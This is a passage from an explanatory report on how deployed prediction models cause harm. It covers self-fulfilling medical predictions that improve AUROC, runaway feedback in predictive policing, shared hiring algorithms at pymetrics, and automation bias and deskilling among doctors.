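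If the bank starts at 10% and keeps retraining, its predictions go to 15%, 17.5%, 18.75% and so on towards 20%. They settle because each change in the prediction moves the default rate by only half as much. If each point of predicted risk added more than a point of defaults, the predictions would keep climbing. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this condition. Repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

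ε < γ / β

where ε measures how far the data move for a given change in the model, γ how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best fit, and β how strongly changes in the data or the model alter the slope of the error. In the bank's case γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds. Where it fails, retraining may cycle or run away.

To check whether a model is stable, the bank only has to refit it on the data that the model produces. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that certifying a model as optimal is much harder, because the bank would have to compare every possible model on the data that each would produce. They add that neither property implies the other in general, although a stable model can be close to optimal under some assumptions.

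A stable or optimal model doesn't necessarily make people better off, because the risk measures only prediction errors. The bank's optimal model happens to suit borrowers. But suppose a model predicts death for every patient in intensive care, and doctors withdraw treatment from anyone predicted to die. All the patients die and the model makes no errors, so it is both stable and optimal. The definitions also leave out the case where nobody uses a model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the effect of introducing a model can't be defined within the 2020 framework.

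A model can pass accuracy tests after launch because its predictions influenced the outcomes it is tested against. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape the data and still make predictions that a given set of statistical checks can't distinguish from the true outcomes. The paper also discusses whether such predictors are worth having.

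### A harmful model with a better score

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, studied models that harm patients while their AUROC holds steady or rises. Their main example is hypothetical. A hospital gives radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer, and experts advise it to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It decides to keep the treatment for those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model leads doctors to stop treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy.

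To see the effect on the hospital's statistics, suppose it has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 60% would survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% would survive six months with treatment and 20% without it.

| | Doctors treat everyone | Doctors treat only slow-growing tumours | Doctors treat only fast-growing tumours |
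|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Survival, all patients | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

In the middle column, 80 patients survive (60 slow, 20 fast) and 120 die (40 slow, 80 fast), which makes 9,600 pairs of a survivor and a patient who died. The model scores the survivor higher in 60 × 80 = 4,800 of them. In another 4,000, both patients come from the same group and have the same score, so each pair counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 6,800 out of 9,600, or 0.71. When doctors treated everyone, it was 6,000 out of 10,000, or 0.60.

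Withholding treatment leads to twenty more deaths but makes the model look better, because it widens the gap between the two groups. The hospital could have halved the number of treatments without losing anyone by treating only the fast-growing tumours (last column). If it had compared the two policies by AUROC, it would have chosen the one with more deaths.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model's AUROC can't fall after deployment if doctors previously treated everyone (or no one), the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of survival, and doctors use the model to treat only the patients with the best predicted survival. This holds however well the model did in earlier tests. In their simulations, harmful models appeared with ordinary treatment effects, and the AUROC of some rose by more than 0.1. The proof covers a very simple case, with one yes-or-no input, a fixed threshold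 and an unchanging mix of patients, and the researchers leave more realistic cases to later work.

When treatment is scarce, as when ventilators run short in a pandemic, any rationing rule will leave somebody worse off than unlimited supply would, so comparing the model with treating everyone may be unfair. Even then, the model may be the wrong way to ration, as the last two columns of the table show. Deciding how to ration requires an estimate of how much each patient would gain from treatment. A prediction of survival under past practice doesn't provide one, so the researchers recommend models that predict the outcome with and without treatment.

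### How retraining locks the harm in

A calibration check is more informative than AUROC here. The model predicts 60% survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive. It predicts 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them survive. van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model calibrated on past data stays perfectly calibrated in use only if it changes nobody's chance of the outcome, either because doctors treat patients as before or because the changes in treatment have no effect.

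A failed calibration check shows that something has changed, but not why. Perhaps the hospital has begun to admit sicker patients. If staff assume the cause is ordinary distribution shift, they will respond as usual by retraining the model on recent records.

The retrained model correctly predicts 60% survival for slow-growing tumours and 20% for fast-growing ones. Doctors still treat only the slow-growing tumours, so retraining on the next round of data produces the same model, which makes it performatively stable. Calibration is now perfect, and AUROC is still 0.71. The average squared error has fallen to 0.20, from 0.24 when doctors treated everyone, so the harmful model scores better even on performative risk. The case for withholding treatment also looks stronger, because the predicted survival of untreated patients is now 20% instead of 40%.

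From then on, the hospital's new records contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital can't learn from these records that radiotherapy would have helped, however many it collects. Human decisions can distort records in the same way without a model, as they did for the asthma patients in the pneumonia data described earlier.

In *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026) propose that organisations record each outcome together with the model version, the prediction, the rule for acting on it, the action taken and any human override. They acknowledge that such a log wouldn't show what would have happened if the organisation had acted differently. But an analyst could at least see that the patients with poor survival were the ones who had lost their treatment. At present, the prediction, the decision and the outcome are often stored in separate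 software systems, sometimes in separate organisations.

### Models that look worse because they helped

A prediction can also prevent the outcome it describes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, gives hospital readmission as an example. A model flags a patient as likely to return, a nurse makes follow-up calls, and the patient stays well, so the prediction looks like a false alarm in the records.

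Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 40% risk of a heart attack and the other half have a 10% risk. A new model identifies the first half, and doctors give them a drug that cuts their risk to 20%. The share of patients who have heart attacks falls from 25% to 15%, and the model's AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer together. A manager who looks only at AUROC might switch off a model that is preventing 40% of heart attacks.

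Retraining causes a different problem here. Suppose doctors prescribe the drug when the predicted risk is above 30%. A model refitted on the new records gives the first group a risk of 20%, so doctors stop prescribing and the risk goes back to 40%. Doctors resume prescribing after the next refit and stop again after the one that follows. The convergence condition fails because, near the threshold, a tiny change in the prediction changes whether half the patients get the drug.

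Keeping older records in the training data helps for a while. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical models degrade, cites a study of feedback loops in which retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. In the clinic's case, the estimate for the first group stays above 30% only until records of treated patients outnumber records of untreated ones. A model that accounted for who had received the drug would avoid the problem.

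Whether a change in AUROC is good news therefore depends on what the model predicts and on what doctors did before. van Amsterdam and colleagues list the possibilities for their simple setting:

| Doctors now treat | Before the model, they treated | If AUROC rises, the model | If AUROC falls, the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harmed patients | Helped |
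| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Helped | Harmed patients |
| Those likely to have a good outcome | No one | Helped | Harmed patients |
| Those likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harmed patients | Helped |

The cancer example belongs in the last row and the heart drug in the first. The researchers suggest that this effect might also help explain the University of Michigan's poor result for Epic's sepsis model, since an alert that leads to early treatment can prevent the illness it predicted. AUROC alone can't show whether this happened. A silent trial, with the scores hidden from staff, removes the effect from the accuracy figures, although it can't show whether acting on the scores helps patients.

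### Police patrols and the crimes they find

A prediction in medicine can change what happens to a patient, and one in policing can also change which events are recorded. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) gives the standard mathematical account. In its model, a city has two neighbourhoods and one police officer. An urn holds a ball for every recorded crime, red for one neighbourhood and black for the other. Each day the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour.

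The model assumes that the department records only the number of crimes in each place and patrols in proportion to those numbers. Officers find crime at each neighbourhood's true rate, so nobody in the model is prejudiced. The true rates never change, so patrols don't deter anyone.

If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the split of patrols settles at a level that depends on the starting records and early luck, and it may be far from equal. If the rates differ at all, for instance 11% against 10%, the share of patrols going to the neighbourhood with the higher rate eventually approaches 100%.

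"Eventually" can mean a very long time when the rates are close. If each neighbourhood starts with 100 recorded crimes and we ignore chance, the 11% neighbourhood's share of recorded crimes reaches 60% after the officer has found about 14,000 crimes, and 75% after about 24 million. With rates of 20% and 10%, the higher-rate neighbourhood's share reaches 75% after only 1,000. The urn model therefore gives much more reason to worry about neighbourhoods with clearly different rates than about those with nearly identical ones.

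Lock-in happens far faster if the department always patrols the neighbourhood with the most recorded crime. A neighbourhood with one more recorded crime on the first day then gets every later patrol, even if it actually has less crime, because no officers are in the other neighbourhood to record any. Programs that list the top-ranked areas for patrol work more like this than like the urn model. Ensign and colleagues also ran PredPol, a commercial program later renamed Geolitica, on crime data from Oakland, California, and found the same feedback.

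Residents' crime reports don't depend on where the officer is, and in the model they weaken the feedback loop but don't eliminate it. Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the data before the program receives it, discarding more of the crimes that officers discover in heavily patrolled places. If two places have crime rates of 11% and 10%, their shares of patrols then settle at about 52% and 48%. The program doesn't need to change, so a police force could do this with software it can't inspect.

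Reports from residents are also biased. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work with artificial crime data for Bogotá, in which two prediction methods identified too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom report crimes. The experiment involved no patrols, so feedback can't have caused the error.

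Semsar's team simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive programs with hot-spots policing, the older practice of patrolling wherever past crime was highest. Feedback biased the patrols under both, so switching off the software wouldn't remove the feedback if the police went back to hot-spots maps. The predictive methods were fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but their bias grew faster, so they might do worse over a longer period. In some runs, including those with PredPol trained on all crime records from 2018 and 2019, the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods. In an earlier simulation of drug policing in Oakland, they went to poor and minority neighbourhoods. The direction of the bias seems to depend on a city's records.

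Less evidence comes from actual patrols. Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Los Angeles, published in 2018, in which human analysts chose 20 hotspots on some days and an algorithm chose them on others. The trial found no significant racial difference in arrests between the two sets of days. It compared the algorithm with analysts who may have had the same bias, and it didn't examine where patrols ended up after long use, so it doesn't rule out feedback. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites an investigation by the news organisation The Markup, which found that mapping software in the US often made far more predictions for neighbourhoods that weren't mostly white. This is evidence of uneven policing, but past enforcement, differences in reporting or a feedback loop could each produce it.

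### How often it happens

Fybish and Susnjak describe performative prediction as common, occurring whenever a model makes predictions about people. That is plausible if any effect counts, however small. But the effects may not usually be large enough to matter, and predictions that staff ignore have no effect.

There are far fewer measured cases than theorems. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, knew of no dataset collected specifically to study whether predictions change individual outcomes. They ran their test on records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Position affected clicks among men (*p* = 0.014) but not detectably among women (*p* = 0.87). Even among men the effect was tiny, and the test detected it in only about half of samples of 100,000. An item's position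 on a page also isn't really a prediction. The exercise shows that the test can run on real data, but it provides little evidence about hospitals or courts.

Many institutions couldn't tell from the data they keep whether a prediction was wrong or led someone to change the outcome. Wisconsin gave schools a dropout risk score for every pupil in grades 6 to 9 from 2012 to 2023, according to Liu and colleagues. The state's education department said the scores could lead to help that kept pupils in school. But it gave schools no firm guidance on how to act on a score and didn't systematically record what they did. If a pupil with a high risk score graduated, the score may have been wrong, or a teacher may have helped because of it.

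Van Amsterdam and colleagues use a proof, a hypothetical example and simulations to argue that predictions in medicine can become harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. They also name a practice that carries this risk. Doctors use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, specifically to avoid treating patients aggressively when the outlook is poor. The proof can't establish whether any patients have lost a treatment that would have helped them.

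### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

A useful model gives different predictions to people who already differ, so comparing their outcomes isn't enough to show whether the predictions had an effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl therefore propose intervention testing. Before anyone trains a model, the organisation assigns predictions to some people at random, lets staff act on them as usual, and compares the outcomes. Because the assignment was random, a difference in outcomes between the groups means that the predictions caused it.

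If the outcome occurs in a share *a* of one group and *b* of the other, their formula for the number of people needed in each group is

*N* = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] ÷ [2(*a* − *b*)²]

For the fast-growing tumours, with survival of 40% and 20%, *N* is about 40. For a difference of one percentage point, 50% against 49%, it is about 19,000. At these sizes, the test would miss the effect about half the time, because an average result only just reaches statistical significance. Having an 80% chance of detecting the effect requires roughly twice as many people.

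The simple version of the test also assumes that predictions affect everyone in the same way. If a prediction helps one group as much as it harms another, the averages match and the test detects no effect. Like monitoring, the test is slow where outcomes take years to appear. The most serious difficulty is ethical, because a random prediction about a cancer patient could lead to random treatment.

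Other designs avoid random predictions. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which randomly selects the doctors who can see the model. Comparing all the patients of doctors with and without access shows directly whether the model helps. They consider this safer than monitoring predictive performance, which is what regulators mostly ask for, or making a before-and-after comparison like the one for the liver score. Fybish and Susnjak also cover hold-out sets, groups of people whose cases staff handle without the model. A hold-out set supplies records unaffected by the model for retraining, but if the model helps, the people in the set miss the benefit.

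When a model triggers an action at a fixed threshold, researchers can estimate the action's effect by comparing people just above the threshold with people just below it, who are otherwise nearly alike. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts this method to models that keep updating and tests it in simulations based on a model of cardiovascular risk. The method measures the effect only near the threshold, so it wouldn't show what happens to patients at very high risk.

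A hospital may also want to know how accurate a model would be if nobody intervened. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, show why including treated patients distorts the answer. In a trial that treats half the participants, only about a quarter of the comparisons behind an overall AUROC are between two untreated people. Pausing the intervention would solve this, but the hospital would have to redeploy the staff who provide it. Using only the trial's control group also works, but it discards half the data. The researchers instead reweight the treated patients so that they resemble the people who would, or would not, have had the outcome without treatment. They tested this method on synthetic data and two real datasets, one of which they had turned into a simulated trial of antibiotics. In these experiments, it identified the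 better of two models more reliably than using the control group alone.

Some effects will be undetectable with any of these methods. Gower-Winter and Krempl argue that if the effects are subtle and a large enough test would be too expensive or unethical, it may be wrong to use a model unless another method can detect them. A strict rule like this would also block many helpful models, since a small benefit is as hard to detect as a small harm. But if a model lowers survival by one percentage point, a trial with 1,000 patients in each group would probably miss the effect, and 10,000 more people would die if a health service used the model on a million patients.

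## Harms that arise between systems, users and institutions

Each hospital and police force described so far relied on a single model, and could in principle have found the harm by studying that model and how its own staff used it. Emergent harms are harder to find because they come from several parts acting together. For example, two doctors may each prescribe a safe dose of a drug to the same patient, who falls ill because the two drugs interact.

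A harm is emergent in the strict sense when every part meets its own specification but the parts together cause damage. An emergent harm isn't necessarily a surprise, which depends on what people expected. Drug interactions are emergent, for example, but pharmacists can look them up in reference books. The liver score's low ranking of cancer patients surprised its managers but wasn't emergent, because the fault was in the score itself.

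Whether a harm counts as emergent also depends on what the specifications cover. Suppose a company that sells hiring software promised that its customers would never all reject the same applicant. If they all did, the harm would be an ordinary failure to meet the specification. But an employer has little reason to ask for such a promise, because it is only trying to fill its own vacancies.

Many emergent harms come from treating events as independent when they are linked. If ten employers each reject half of their applicants, and their decisions are independent, an applicant's chance of ten rejections is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. If all ten use the same score and cut-off, that chance is one in two. Each employer's rejection rate is the same in both cases, so no employer could tell the difference from its own records.

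### One vendor and 156 employers

An algorithmic monoculture exists when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field grows the same crop. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) explains that monocultures form partly because few organisations have the resources to build their own systems. At the time, more than 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used the same screening service.

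*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the first study of one vendor's hiring decisions across many employers. The vendor, pymetrics, screens job applicants with online games. It gave the researchers its records from December 2018 to December 2022 and could not veto their findings. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, many of them very large companies.

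Applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in pymetrics' database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those above 0.5, on average 58% of the applicants for a position. The researchers couldn't see employers' final decisions, so they treat applicants who weren't recommended as rejected. This assumption is reasonable because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for staff to read.

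American regulators look for "adverse impact", a gap between groups that is large enough to justify an investigation. The four-fifths rule covers the size of the gap. An investigator divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. A second test checks whether chance could explain the gap:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

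Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the other group, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. If *z* is at least 1.96, a gap this large would appear less than 5% of the time between groups with the same underlying rate.

Suppose a model recommends 120 of 200 White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants for a position. The rates are 60% and 45%, a ratio of 0.75, and *z* is about 2.5, so the position shows adverse impact. If the rates were the same but there were only 40 White and 20 Black applicants, *z* would be 1.1, and the gap could easily be chance.

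Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all applications and found no gap that would prompt an investigation. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data, but a different one when they tested each position separately:

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Ratio to the White rate | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1 |
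| Positions tested separately | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The researchers tested only positions where enough applicants had reported their race, so the 10.6% refers to 772 positions, not all 1,746. They also used a stricter significance threshold because they ran hundreds of tests. Without that adjustment, the figure for Black applicants would have been 17.6%. If the models with adverse impact had recommended every group at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

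Pooling hid these gaps. In an extreme example from Bommasani and colleagues, a vendor recommends only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses, yet the pooled recommendation rates for men and women match. US guidelines assess discrimination job by job, but New York City's guidance on its law about hiring algorithms appears to tell auditors to merge a vendor's data from several employers, which would repeat the mistake of pooling.

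Adverse impact at one position is not an emergent harm by the strict definition, since anyone with the data could find it by testing that position's model alone. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before release, and an outside team that it funded inspected seven models and found that their training included a constraint meant to do this. The adverse impact may have arisen because the real applicants for a job differed from the people on whom pymetrics checked the model, but the study doesn't establish the cause. It also doesn't show that any employer broke the law, which depends partly on whether a fairer model would have served the employer equally well. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups, so the number of people affected is probably higher than the table implies, and the percentages could be too high or too low.

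### Applicants whom every model rejected

The emergent harm in this case is systemic rejection, where an applicant gets no recommendation for any of the positions they apply to. It happened to 10% of the people who applied to four positions and 4% of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten (about 21 people). Most applicants, 84%, applied to a single position.

Sharing a vendor can link employers' decisions in two ways. The more direct link occurs when two employers use the same model, so an applicant who fails at one also fails at the other. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that served more than one company, but few people had applied to two companies with the same model. More commonly, decisions are linked because they use the same game results. Pymetrics stores an applicant's results and reuses them for 330 days, so one poor performance can count against the applicant in every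 Pymetrics application during that time, even when the positions use different models.

To judge whether 4% is a lot, the researchers calculated how many applicants would have failed everywhere if the decisions had been independent. For a person who applies to *k* positions with recommendation rates *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, that chance is

(1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ)

and the baseline is the average of this figure over all such applicants. The actual rate was above the baseline for every number of applications, by far more than chance could explain.

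But independence is a demanding standard, because it describes what would happen if each of the ten employers assessed a different random person. Real applicants differ, so employers who never shared any software would still tend to reject the same weak candidates. The two cases below use invented numbers to show how much this matters. In both, the average rejection rate is 45%, and each employer decides separately about each applicant.

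| Share of applicants rejected everywhere | After four applications | After ten |
|---|---|---|
| Invented: every applicant has a 45% chance of rejection each time | 4% | 0.03% |
| Invented: one applicant in ten has a 90% chance, the rest 40% | 9% | 3.5% |
| Observed at pymetrics | 10% | 4% |

Differences between applicants could therefore produce figures close to the observed ones without any shared algorithm. The people who applied to ten positions are also more likely to be those whom employers keep rejecting, since someone who gets a job after the second application usually stops applying.

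Bommasani and colleagues tried to answer this with data from an earlier experiment, in which economists sent about 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment closely matched the independence baseline. But the economists had written the résumés to be equally appealing to each employer, so the match shows only that the baseline works when applicants are alike, not that independent employers' decisions about real, unequal applicants would be as independent.

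The researchers had no separate measure of ability, and they acknowledge they can't say whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well. They established that rejections clustered on the same people, but not how much of the clustering came from using one vendor. In a follow-up, researchers could ask a sample of applicants to play the games again, or have an unrelated company assess them. If many of those who had failed everywhere then passed, the shared game results would be the main cause of the clustering.

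Because pymetrics' models always give the same output for the same input, the team could also calculate what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They sampled 1,000 applicants at random and got results for 939 of them from 495 models. At least 52 models (11%) recommended each of these people, so no one in the sample would have been rejected by every employer's model.

A person recommended by only 52 of the 495 models still has about a one in three chance of being rejected from all ten of ten randomly chosen positions, and some of the 52 models may be for jobs in another country or profession. A more realistic version of the analysis included only models that had assessed someone who also applied to one of the positions the person had actually chosen, an average of 145 models per applicant. In this version, the rate of systemic rejection fell below 0.1% only after 25 applications,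 compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. Even then, a recommendation only gets an application to a human recruiter.

### Does a shared algorithm put more people out of work?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that employers who share a hiring algorithm don't leave more people without a job. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. A candidate rejected by one employer isn't necessarily rejected by the next, because the first employer's choice has left the pool and the runner-up now ranks first.

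Their smallest example has three candidates and two firms, which each hire one candidate in turn. If both firms use the same ranking, there are six possible rankings, and a given candidate comes last and is not hired in two of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs, and the same candidate is not hired in 12. If every ranking is equally likely, the candidate's chance of not being hired is one in three either way.

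Critics also worry that a shared algorithm will exclude a whole racial or social group. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this depends on the algorithms available. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group is excluded, while using many gives each group some chance. If no algorithm ranks a whole group at the bottom, a single shared algorithm can't exclude one, but a mixture can, because people whom every firm ranks second may all miss out. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination is easier to find and correct when one ranking determines who is hired.

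These arguments are convincing about how many people are out of work, but less so about how long the same people stay out. Long unemployment damages people's health and their later chances of an interview, so ten people out of work for a year may suffer more than 120 people out of work for a month each. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent performance, so its ranking changes from year to year. That reply is weaker for pymetrics, which scored people on traits such as risk-taking and kept the results for 330 days. Nobody has followed the applicants in the pymetrics data to find out how long they went without a job.

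Researchers also disagree about what counts as a loss. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who worked on both the early theory and the pymetrics study, argues that people screened out by software never had a real opportunity, because no human considered them. Hedden and Raghavan think that reaching a human recruiter is worth little to someone who doesn't then get the job. They compare a screened-out applicant to a sports team that misses the playoffs but still had a chance of the title when the season began.

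Hedden and Raghavan take seriously the objection that sharing an algorithm leads to worse hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person, using either their own ranking or a more accurate one that both can buy. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other firm does, yet the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had used their own. A mistake in the shared ranking affects both firms, whereas separate rankings contain different mistakes and together hold more information. The loss is emergent in the strict sense, because each firm chooses sensibly and the shared ranking is the best product available. One remedy would be to average the scores of many algorithms, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that rival firms could do this in practice.

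### When people rely on the system

Institutions often count on a person to catch a system's errors, and assume that the person's mistakes are independent of the system's. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard evidence against it, can undermine that assumption. So can deskilling, in which people who have come to rely on a machine get worse at doing the task without it.

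*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' judgement, describes the clearest experiment on automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the size of the drop doesn't carry over to hospitals. In another experiment, wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert, which suggests that the problem is not specific to advice from machines.

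A system can also mislead by failing to flag something. Ten readers from the British screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

Some simple arithmetic shows what this costs. If a tool flags a share *a* of all cancers, the doctor accepts every correct flag, and the doctor finds a share *r* of the rest, then together they find

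*a* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

With a tool that flags 90% of cancers, the doctor and tool together find 97.1% if *r* stays at 71% and 93.9% if it drops to 39%. Reliance on the tool therefore more than doubles the share of cancers missed, from 2.9% to 6.1%. But a doctor who finds 71% of all cancers alone still does much better with the tool. The doctor and tool together would do worse than the doctor alone only if the tool flagged less than about 52% of cancers.

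The best trial evidence also suggests that the benefit of AI support can outweigh the harm from over-reliance. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual reading by two radiologists. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support; an increase would have shown that many cases were being missed. Radiologists may still have missed some cancers in that trial because they relied too much on the AI.

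### The Polish colonoscopy study

Loss of skill is harder to measure, because researchers have to observe people working without a tool they normally use. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) draws on an unusual opportunity to do this. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using software that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor inspects the bowel. During a trial, the clinics used the software on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies without AI from the three months before its introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after.

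The study measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. All 19 doctors were experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma or cancer | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
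| After AI, on days without it | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI, on days with it | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same, and the doctors found eight cancers after the change compared with six before.

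Besides the software, the clinics' caseload changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, which was of similar length. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have spent less time on each inspection. Budzyń and colleagues list this as a possible confounder but had no data on inspection times.

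The last row of the table shows that even with the software on, doctors found adenomas less often than before it arrived, although that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in those trials had become worse at working without it. But a change in patients or workload could also explain why both later rates were lower. Part of the fall may be regression to the mean, since rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest at the start.

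If the software did cause the fall, the doctors may have been paying less attention on days when nothing on the screen prompted them, rather than losing skill. Budzyń and colleagues play down the effect of time, arguing that the abilities of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change within a few months. The same reasoning makes it unlikely that the doctors forgot how to recognise an adenoma.

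Outside experts drew different conclusions from the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the finding but saw it as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise one part of a task less and focus more on others. They argued that this becomes dangerous only if a hospital lets the skills it needs in an emergency disappear. They recommended that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with the software off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that only proper trials could settle the question.

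Later evidence has not confirmed the loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. They counted how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
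| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was gone. For the experienced doctors, though, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The trial also tested a different situation, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may exist while doctors are using AI and fade after they stop.

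A Japanese study fits that explanation less well. Its doctors alternated between colonoscopies with and without AI for three years, and *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) reports that detection without AI did not decline. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss, and the researchers acknowledge that the patients examined with and without AI probably differed in unmeasured ways. Sánchez, whose review covers the Polish study but neither of the later ones, calls the Polish result an early signal. The Norwegian and Japanese results further weaken the case for a lasting loss of skill, though a temporary lapse on days without AI remains possible.

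### Does complexity make these harms unpredictable?

Some writers argue that nobody can list emergent harms in advance. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, sets out the case by distinguishing complicated systems from complex ones. Complicated systems, such as most traditionally engineered systems, have many parts, but an expert with enough information can predict what they will do by studying those parts separately. This doesn't work for a complex system, because its behaviour comes from interactions between the parts. Small changes can have large effects, which may take years to appear.

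Companies and users also adapt to a new system and to any rules about it, which changes the situation that analysts assessed. Paz concludes that laws sorting AI systems into risk classes are bound to fail, because risk arises from these interactions and is not a fixed property of a system. On this view, better risk assessments wouldn't make such laws work.

The first part of the argument is sound, and the pymetrics case supports it. Testing one employer's model could not have revealed that the same people were failing everywhere. But this shows only that analysts must study the parts together, and they might still learn something by doing so.

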